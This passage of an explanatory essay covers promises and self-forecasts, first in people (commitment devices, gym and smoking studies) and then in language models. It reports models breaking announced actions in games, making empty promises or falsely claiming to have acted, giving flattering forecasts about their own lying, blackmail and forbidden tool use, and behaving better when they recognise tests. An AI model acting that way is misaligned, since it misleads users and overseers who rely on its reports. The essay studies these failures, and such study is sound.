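A reason for choosing B over C counts only if it doesn't also favor B over A. Sparing the mother's feelings counts, because a kind call would spare them too, but getting a laugh doesn't, because Pierre would also lose the laugh if he kept the secret. White calls this an anti-opportunism constraint, since it stops people from benefiting from their own expected failures.

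White's rule has trouble with a smoker named Patty, who has just resolved to quit. She keeps an almost full pack of cigarettes because she will probably relapse, and having the pack would then save her 10 dollars. The rule permits this, but keeping the pack makes a relapse more likely. White considers a further rule that would give less weight to costs like the 10 dollars, but isn't sure it's necessary. If quitting is worth 10,000 dollars to Patty, raising her chance of quitting by a tenth of a percentage point is enough to justify throwing the pack away.

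Schwenkler and Bierson, in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, think White's rule excludes too much. In their example, a billionaire will make a huge gift to charity if someone trains for and completes a marathon. That person would probably give up the training, and registering would mean missing their child's piano recital. White's rule has the implausible result that the recital can't count against registering, because it would do so even if the person were sure to finish. Schwenkler and Bierson also point out that people consider other candidates' reliability when filling a job. Someone who would make a cowardly firefighter should consider that before taking a post from a braver candidate.

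They explain Pierre's mistake differently. Being trusted with a friend's secret works like a rule of chess, which forbids certain moves instead of making them less attractive. Pierre isn't allowed to weigh the secret against a laugh, whatever he expects to do later. They think promises work the same way. If so, someone's doubts about whether they will keep a promise matter most before they make it, when the rule doesn't yet apply. Afterwards, those doubts can still be a reason to get help or warn the other person, but not to break the promise early.

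### What the recipient needs

Someone who receives a promise may not need the promisor to predict anything. A caterer who asks how many guests will come needs a forecast, but a client who hires a translator only needs some reason to expect the translation. That reason could be the translator's fee or the translator's self-knowledge. If someone else will cover the client's losses, the client may not need to expect the translation at all.

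Suppose Ana needs a document translated by Monday. If Ben promises to do it and delivers, she gains 100 dollars after paying his fee. If he doesn't deliver, she loses 200. An agency would certainly deliver, but after its higher fee she would gain only 10. Ben says there is a 90% chance that he will deliver, but his forecasts are worthless. Each weekend something tempts him to stop working, and its value to him is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 200 dollars. He keeps working if that value is less than what he would lose by stopping. If all he would lose is a fee of 100 dollars, he delivers half the time, and Ana loses 50 dollars on average by hiring him.

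Suppose Ben also puts down a $60 deposit, which he loses if he doesn't deliver. He then resists any temptation worth less than $160, so he delivers 80% of the time.

| Arrangement | Ben delivers | Ana's average result |
|---|---|---|
| No deposit | 50% | −50 |
| Forfeited deposit goes to charity | 80% | +40 |
| Forfeited deposit goes to Ana | 80% | +52 |
| Deposit goes to charity, and Ben counts it at half its value | 65% | −5 |

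With the deposit, Ana does better with Ben than with the agency, and she can work this out without Ben's forecast of his own behavior. She does need a rough idea of what tempts him, but she wouldn't if the deposit were 210 dollars and went to her, because she would then end up with at least 10 dollars whatever he did.

In the last row of the table, Ben would lose the deposit only months later, so it influences him less over the weekend, and Ana should use the agency. A deposit also can't make Ben deliver if he doesn't know the language well enough, though it can still compensate Ana. And somebody has to judge whether he has delivered, which is easier for a translation than for a promise to be more considerate.

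Ben's willingness to put down the money shouldn't reassure her much either. If he thinks he has a 95% chance of delivering, he expects to lose only 3 dollars of the deposit on average. If he knew the true figure was 80%, he would expect to lose 12. Overconfident people will therefore be the most willing to offer deposits.

Ben may also come to see the deposit as the price of a free weekend. Schwenkler and Bierson cite the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between a fine, which punishes a breach of duty, and a tax on a permitted activity. They imagine one place that bans dumping chemicals in a river, with a 1,000-dollar fine, and another that allows it for a 1,000-dollar fee. A company that dumps pays the same amount in either place, but it breaks a rule only in the first. If Ben sees the deposit as a fee, it may weaken whatever sense of obligation he had.

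### Binding oneself

People can also use such arrangements on themselves. A commitment device removes a future option or changes its price. In the earlier cinema example, a sophisticated agent used its ticket on the worst film, worth 3, because it correctly predicted that it would never hold out for the last film, worth 13. It could instead give the ticket to a friend who will return it in week 4. In week 1 the last film feels worth 6.5 to the agent, 3.5 more than the worst film, so it would give up as much as 3.5 that week for the friend's help. A charge of 2 for going in week 3, due immediately, would also work. Going that week would then be worth 6 and waiting 6.5, so the agent would wait and never pay the charge.

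A naive agent wouldn't pay for either arrangement, because it expects to wait for the last film anyway. Only an agent that expects to deviate from its plan has a reason to buy a commitment device to control its own behavior, though an agent confident that it will follow through may put down a deposit to persuade others.

A gym membership could be a commitment device, since a flat monthly fee makes each extra visit free. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who paid a flat fee of over 70 dollars a month went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid more than 17 dollars per visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost 10 dollars per visit. Over their membership, they paid about 600 dollars more than they would have with passes.

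A sophisticated member might accept that cost to motivate themselves to go. But people on monthly contracts were also 17% more likely to stay enrolled beyond a year than people who had signed up for a whole year, even though they were paying more for the option to cancel. Naivety explains this better. Members seem to have overestimated how often they would go to the gym and how promptly they would cancel if they stopped.

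Randomized experiments show that commitment devices can change behavior, at least for the minority who want them. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a six-month savings account. Those who passed a urine test for nicotine at the end got their money back, and the rest forfeited it to charity. Only 11% of the smokers accepted. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't, and the effect persisted in surprise tests after a year. If the offer affected only the people who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 points.

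Some people know they have a problem but underestimate it, so they choose a commitment device that is too weak. Someone who needs a 40-dollar penalty to keep saving but chooses a 20-dollar one will stop saving anyway and lose the 20 dollars. This mistake seems to be common. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John let low-income bank customers in the Philippines choose their own savings plan and their own penalty for abandoning it. Average savings rose substantially, but 55% of the customers who took the contract defaulted and paid the penalty. A commitment device therefore reduces the need for accurate self-prediction but doesn't remove it, unless someone else sets a penalty large enough to work for almost anyone.

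### Promises that language models make in games

Researchers have recently begun comparing what language models announce with what they then do. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put nine models in six one-round games. Before choosing an action, each model read what it and the other players had supposedly announced. The models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of cases. They did so 72.9% of the time when it would help them without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when it would help them at the group's expense.

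However, the researchers assigned these promises to the models, told each model that its goal was to maximize its payout, and set no penalty for changing course. The results show how much a line in the prompt influences a model's behavior, not whether the model keeps promises it made itself.

In *When Agents Lie* (2026), the same team let models write their own announcements. Five copies of a model played each game for ten rounds, and the researchers repeated this 20 times. In every round, each copy first wrote a private plan stating what it intended to do and what it would announce. It then made its announcement, read the others', and acted. The table shows the share of its announcements that each model broke in two of the games.

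| Model | A game with fewer broken announcements | A game with many |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |

In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so players gain by coordinating. In the games with many broken announcements, players gain by doing something different from the others or by leaving a burden to them. A model's record in one game is therefore a poor guide to whether it will do what it announces in another.

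These experiments also help separate broken promises from failed self-forecasts. In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90% of the breaches were already in the private plan, so those models had predicted their own action correctly and announced a different one. By contrast, in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player has to accept a lower payoff or everyone loses, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements had differed from its plan. It usually announced the action it had planned, then took a different one after reading the other players' announcements, which may have indicated that someone else was going to volunteer.

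The private plans are generated text and may not reflect what produced the choice. Asking the models separately for an intended action and a planned announcement may also have suggested that the two could differ.

A broken announcement isn't always harmful, either. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish at the others' expense. Llama's copies announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one almost every time, for an average payoff of 2.99 each. GPT-5.2's copies all ordered the expensive dish and got 2.00 each. Claude broke all its announcements in this game in the first round but only 6% in the next, after seeing the results. This adjustment required memory of the earlier round.

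Some broken promises may come from confusion about what was promised. *From Apology to Action* (2026) gives examples from a game in which option A means defecting and option B means cooperating. In one, Claude proposed that both players choose B and then chose A while the other player cooperated. In another, it described both players choosing A as cooperation. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens, but a model that misunderstands its promise can't reliably keep it, however well it predicts its own choices.

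### When something else has to keep the promise

In these games, the system that makes an announcement is still running when the time comes to act. That often isn't true of an AI assistant. If a chatbot with no tools promises to remind someone about the rent tomorrow, nothing will run tomorrow unless the user writes again. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call a promise empty if neither the agent's tools nor the system that runs it could carry it out. This depends only on how the agent is set up when it makes the promise, so one can identify an empty promise without waiting to see what happens.

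In one study, models received 293 requests for later action, such as reminders and callbacks. Without tools or any information about when they would run again, four small open models failed in 45.9% of their replies. They made an empty promise in 37.2% and falsely claimed to have already acted in 8.7%. The automated checker sometimes mistook a refusal for a promise, but the failure rate was still at least 31.5% after correcting for this. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of its replies, but it also graded those replies.

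Telling the small models that they couldn't act between messages or remember past conversations reduced their failure rate to 25.0%. These failures occurred because the models lacked information about their setup, which insight into their own motives would not have given them. When the models had a scheduling tool, the same kind of explanation did not change the failure rate. In about 7.6% of the cases where a promise required the tool, they made the promise without using it.

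A model can carry a promise into a new conversation by using a tool to leave a record, such as a scheduled task, a saved note or a ticket for a human colleague. The next copy of the model won't remember the promise, but it can read the record and act on it. Companies already work this way. For example, a hotel honors a booking that a former employee took, because the booking is in the system and the hotel is responsible for it.

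The record is less reliable if the developer has since replaced the model. The new version may respond differently to the same note, and the old version could not have predicted this. The old version's promise is credible only if the operator takes responsibility for it, for example by testing the new version on outstanding commitments and compensating users when it fails to keep them. The operator should also pay any deposit or penalty, because it will still exist and have something to lose.

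Several copies of a model may also make promises at the same time. Two copies working for a restaurant could each promise the last table to a different customer, even if each predicted its own behavior perfectly. A shared booking system would prevent this mistake.

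## What an honest report about one's own future conduct can tell others

A company that wants an AI assistant to handle refunds may first ask it whether it would ever give a refund that company policy forbids if a customer kept pressing for one. If the assistant answers, "I would not do that," the company wants information from this answer rather than a promise, since the assistant has nothing to lose by breaking one. But an honest answer may not contain much information.

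A self-forecast is honest if it matches what the speaker expects to do, and accurate if it matches what the speaker then does. If someone plans to skip a meeting but tells a colleague they will be there, and then goes because their manager calls, they lied but their forecast was accurate. Someone who sincerely says they won't smoke at a party and then smokes was honest but wrong.

### Why the answer was false

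Suppose the assistant says it won't give a forbidden refund and later gives one. It may have lied, or it may not have known how it reacts to pressure. Its developer may have retrained it since it answered. Or giving the answer may have changed its behavior, because the answer was still in the conversation when the customer started pushing.

A company that has kept the old version of the assistant can narrow this down.

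1. It runs the old version through similar conversations in which the answer never appears. If the old version gives forbidden refunds, its answer was false from the start, so it either lied or didn't know.
2. If the old version refuses, the company adds the answer to the conversation. If forbidden refunds now appear, the answer caused them.
3. If the old version still refuses, the company runs the current version. If that one gives forbidden refunds, the retraining is probably responsible.

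An assistant that recognizes tests and behaves better in them could pass all three steps and still misbehave with customers.

Lying and not knowing are the hardest to tell apart, because the difference lies in what the assistant expected when it answered. Its other decisions are some evidence of what it expected. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities that models state with the decisions they make, and uses each to predict the other. The predictions stayed accurate in new domains and with new wording for the most capable models, but got much worse for weaker ones. The same method might expose a false self-forecast. If the assistant says it never gives forbidden refunds but keeps paying for a human to check its work, it seems to expect that it sometimes will give them. But the method could miss a careful liar, which would keep its decisions consistent with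 its forecast.

The pattern of errors can also help distinguish dishonesty from inability, since a liar has most reason to mislead about embarrassing things. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* examined cases where a model's explanation of one answer led every predictor to misjudge its next one. When the task was to guess people's incomes, this happened about 1.4 times as often if the two people differed in education, but differences in sex, race or age had no such effect. The paper concludes that the models had trouble describing their reasoning and weren't hiding social bias. When models forecast their own misbehavior, however, their errors tend to be flattering.

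### The flattering shift

Blandfort and Pawar found that models made more flattering forecasts about themselves than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models' forecasts about themselves were 15 percentage points lower on average. When the models could see the exact test items, the difference was 9 points. The table shows the average forecast minus the measured rate when the models had only a description.

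| Behavior | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail, leaks or worse | −33 | −17 |
| Making forbidden bookings or changes | −12 | −5 |
| Giving up correct answers | −8 | +5 |
| Picking a wrong answer for more points | −2 | +31 |

On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, the models' forecasts about themselves were higher, so they weren't simply giving lower numbers about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the final test results, which makes it less secure than the claims they wrote down in advance. One of those claims, that models would understate their rates, held.

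A flattering shift doesn't always make a forecast worse. In the last row of the table, the models were nearly right about their own average rate and far too pessimistic about AI agents in general. Over all nine evaluations, the typical error was about the same, at 25 points for forecasts about the model itself and 27 for those about agents in general. But the forecasts about the model itself were 19 points too low on average, while those about agents in general were only 7 points too low.

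This is why Blandfort and Pawar call the generic question an equally accurate replacement. It predicts which situations bring out a behavior at least as well as the self-forecast does, and its errors are more evenly split between overestimates and underestimates. The two questions also rank the situations differently, so the generic question isn't just the self-forecast with the bias removed. It is the better question for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release, because underestimating how often the model will resort to blackmail could do much more harm than the extra testing that follows an overestimate.

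Answers were most extreme on PropensityBench, the evaluation with the forbidden tool, where every model denied that it would use the tool. The models also denied that any other model named in the question would use it, and their answers varied only when the question was about AI agents in general. The denial therefore can't be pure self-flattery, and models seem reluctant to attribute this behavior to any particular system.

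More explicit questions made the denials stronger. When a question about earning points on an exam stated that the behavior meant choosing a wrong answer, one Gemini model's average forecast fell from 75% to zero. Blandfort and Pawar think the explicit version sounds more incriminating. The model may also have interpreted the vaguer question as innocent.

The models still gave denials when promised anonymity or asked in the third person. Only Llama 4 Maverick stopped denying when the question was in slang and included a remark that models do this all the time. Its forecasts then correlated with its behavior at about +0.47, so it had some information that its flat denial left out, though perhaps only about AI agents in general. The other models responded to the same question with more denial or noise. Across all the wordings, pressing models for more admissions usually made their answers less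 informative.

These results don't show whether the models were lying. A speaker can sincerely hold a flattering belief about itself, as people often do.

### Daffodils and other good intentions

Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, studied people's belief that they are kinder and more generous than their peers, asking whether people think too well of themselves or too badly of everyone else. Dunning (2013) gives the main figures in *The paradox of knowing*.

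| Act | Said they would | Predicted for their peers | Did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Vote in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In the daffodil study, the students overestimated their own generosity by 40 points and their peers' by 13. They were somewhat too optimistic about their peers in all three cases, so they weren't being cynical about them.

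Even if everyone's forecasts are too high, people might still know better than others whether they themselves will act. In one of the voting studies, this advantage was tiny. Students predicted whether they would vote with a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.48 for strangers who knew five facts about a student's view of the election. Similarly, asking a language model about itself makes its forecast more flattering but hardly more informative.

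Dunning's explanation is that people predict themselves from their intentions and other people from their circumstances. In another experiment, students said they would be about 90% likely to help pick up a spilled jigsaw puzzle, whether alone or in a group. They thought that being in a group would reduce other people's helping from 72% to 50%. It actually fell from 50% to 23%. The students were right that a group discourages helping, but they exempted themselves. (They also overestimated how much their peers would help by more than 20 points, so forecasts about peers aren't always close.)

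People seem to believe forecasts of their own conduct, because they are willing to turn down help based on them. Students offered savings tips and monitoring thought the service would hardly affect whether they kept to their budgets. But among students randomly assigned to it, about 11% more did so.

In three later studies, Balcetis, Dunning and Miller (2008, *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?*) found the same error in people from individualist cultures, who overestimated their generosity or politeness, while people from collectivist cultures were generally more accurate. In one study, children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many sweets they would give away. A week later, those from countries such as Britain gave away many fewer than they had predicted, while those from countries such as Spain gave away about as many as they had predicted.

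These follow-ups aren't independent replications, and people can also underestimate how honestly they will behave. *Published in JESP* (Urban, 2024) describes an attempt by Simen Bø and Hallgeir Sjåstad to replicate an earlier study in which people behaved more honestly than they had predicted. It would be risky to assume that every self-forecast about a moral choice is too optimistic and lower it by a fixed amount.

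Dunning recommends asking what other people would do in the same situation, or letting someone else make the forecast. Blandfort and Pawar give nearly the same advice about language models.

### What carries over to a new conversation

A report can be useful without describing the speaker correctly, as long as it varies with the speaker's behavior. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models for this relationship. Each model filled in a questionnaire about how it intended to act in a task, such as whether it would turn over cards carefully in a gambling game, and then did the task. The researchers repeated this about 54 times per model and task, varying the temperature, the system prompt and the policy that the questionnaire described, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. They then checked whether runs with stronger stated intentions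 also showed more of the matching behavior.

The task was in the same conversation as the questionnaire for half of the comparison and in a new conversation for the other half. The last column shows how closely a model's behavior matched across the two arrangements.

| Task | Report and behavior, same conversation | Report and behavior, separate conversations | Consistency of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
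| Honesty about its confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

For sycophancy, the models' reports were linked to their behavior only while the questionnaire remained in context. The reports were fairly similar whether or not it remained, but the models behaved differently once it was gone. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that asking a model to evaluate a policy tends to make it adopt that policy. The self-forecast thus changes the behavior it is meant to predict, although the wording of the questions may have affected that behavior more than the model's answers did.

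For implicit bias, the link between reported intention and behavior was about as strong in separate conversations as in the same one, but it was negative. When models reported a stronger intention to sort words without bias, their sorting followed stereotypes more. Such a report is misleading if taken at face value, but someone who knew about this pattern could still learn from it by expecting more bias when a model reported a stronger intention to avoid it.

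The link varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With all tasks combined, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link across separate conversations. Qwen 235B's link fell from +0.72 within one conversation to −0.14 across separate ones. Even within one conversation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's link was −0.53, while Claude 4.5 Haiku's was +0.75, so the reliability of one model's reports is a poor guide to that of another model from the same developer.

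Questions about specific intentions predicted behavior much better than questions about personality. The Big Five, a standard inventory of broad traits such as agreeableness, predicted almost nothing, even within one conversation. It doesn't strongly predict particular acts in people either.

Companies often give an assistant a persona, and Kocielnik and colleagues tested 30 personas. With personas, the models' reports usually became more consistent from one conversation to the next, but no model gained a link between report and behavior that it had lacked. In the honesty task, the link weakened from +0.53 to +0.38. A company that gives its assistant a cautious persona may therefore get a cautious self-description without more cautious behavior.

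A model's report can help others predict its conduct even if the model has no idea how it behaves. For example, a system prompt might make the model both sound careful and act carefully. That correlation may be enough for someone who only wants a warning sign.

### Preferences that predict advice

What a model says in one conversation sometimes predicts very well what it does in another. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models which entity they preferred in every pairing of 72, and, in separate queries, which of two entities a user should donate to. The rankings derived from the two sets of answers had a correlation between 0.94 and 0.98.

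These two questions are almost the same. A model that thinks one charity does more good than another can use that judgment to answer both, without predicting its own behavior. The donation prompt also described the choice as subjective, which may have encouraged models to give their own opinions.

All five models also refused to give donation advice more often when they liked the entities less. Three of them cited neutrality in 27–30% of refusals involving the least preferred entities, but in only 1–2% of those involving the most preferred. A user who read one such refusal would see the model claim neutrality, but could not tell that it gave this reason far more often for entities it liked less.

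The models' preferences were a poor guide to how well they worked. When told that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for an entity, two models did better for entities they preferred (by less than one percentage point, according to Slama and colleagues), one did slightly worse and two showed no difference. On complex tasks for AI agents, preferences had no detectable effect. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also reports a gap between models' preferences and their behavior, but notes that one might influence the other in settings it didn't test.

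### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to try to be consistent and to predict its own behavior accurately when asked. It lists this among the ways to be honest and transparent with Anthropic, the companies that build on Claude, and users.

The word "try" matters because a model can be honest about what it expects but can't ensure that it is well informed. The constitution acknowledges that training may leave Claude with mistaken beliefs or flawed values that it isn't aware of. A model with such a flaw could sincerely follow the instruction and still give a false forecast.

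The constitution also asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. This may be the more useful request for anyone relying on Claude's forecasts, because if Claude met it, developers could measure its behavior in tests and depend much less on what it said about itself.

A developer can also make behavior easier to forecast. The constitution lists a few things Claude should never do, whatever arguments or instructions it receives, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. In announcing the document, Anthropic says such rules can make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test. A model that reliably followed them would be like the steady agent, which takes the same option whatever anyone forecasts, and it could predict its refusals without knowing much else about itself. But Anthropic leaves most decisions to Claude's judgment,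 because fixed rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, which are also the situations where a self-forecast is hardest to make.

Developers publish test results for their models in system cards or model cards, but methods for checking what models say about themselves are still immature. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* quotes the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic says it lacks "viable dedicated evaluations" of whether the model's stated reasoning is faithful.

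### A forecast that others can check

An agent that doesn't know exactly what it will do can still report honestly, and usefully, if it gives a probability, the evidence behind it, the conditions under which it applies and a record that others can inspect. The refund assistant might say:

> In 200 test conversations where customers kept pressing for a forbidden refund, my current version gave one in 8 (4%), so the true rate is probably between 2% and 8%. The tests didn't include customers who threaten legal action. The company has the transcripts.

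Suppose a forbidden refund costs the company 300 dollars on average, and having a human check a conversation costs 5 dollars and catches the mistake. If the chance of a forbidden refund is 4%, the company would lose an average of 12 dollars per unchecked conversation, so checking is worthwhile. It would be worthwhile even at 2%, where the average loss is 6 dollars. If the company had believed the agent's "I would not do that", it would have skipped the checks.

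The company can also check whether the forecast was accurate. It should expect roughly 20 to 80 forbidden refunds in the next 1,000 such conversations. If it finds 150, it can use the report to look for the reason, starting with whether the transcripts show 8 forbidden refunds in the 200 tests. If they do, the company can repeat the tests with the same version of the assistant. A rate still near 4% would suggest that real customers differ from the test ones, or that the assistant had recognized the tests. If the assistant had said only "I would not do that", a single forbidden refund would have proved the statement wrong without showing how often to expect another.

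Sharing the report could change the rate, because customers who learn that persistence sometimes works may push harder. The rate could then rise from 4% to 10%. The company can keep the figure to itself, or publish it, measure again, and update it until it matches what happens. It also shouldn't reward the assistant for accuracy alone, because a forecaster that can influence the outcome may score better by giving a false forecast.

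The assistant adds little by reporting the 4% figure, since anyone could work it out from the transcripts. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models records of past behavior, the models used other models' records about as well as their own. But the company may not know everything that affects the forecast. If somebody has since added an instruction to keep customers happy no matter what, an honest assistant would mention it and say that the 4% may no longer apply.

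If the assistant has no test record, it should say so. It could then give its estimate for AI assistants in general, explain that it has no evidence that it is better than others, and suggest that the company run some tests before giving it access to the refunds.
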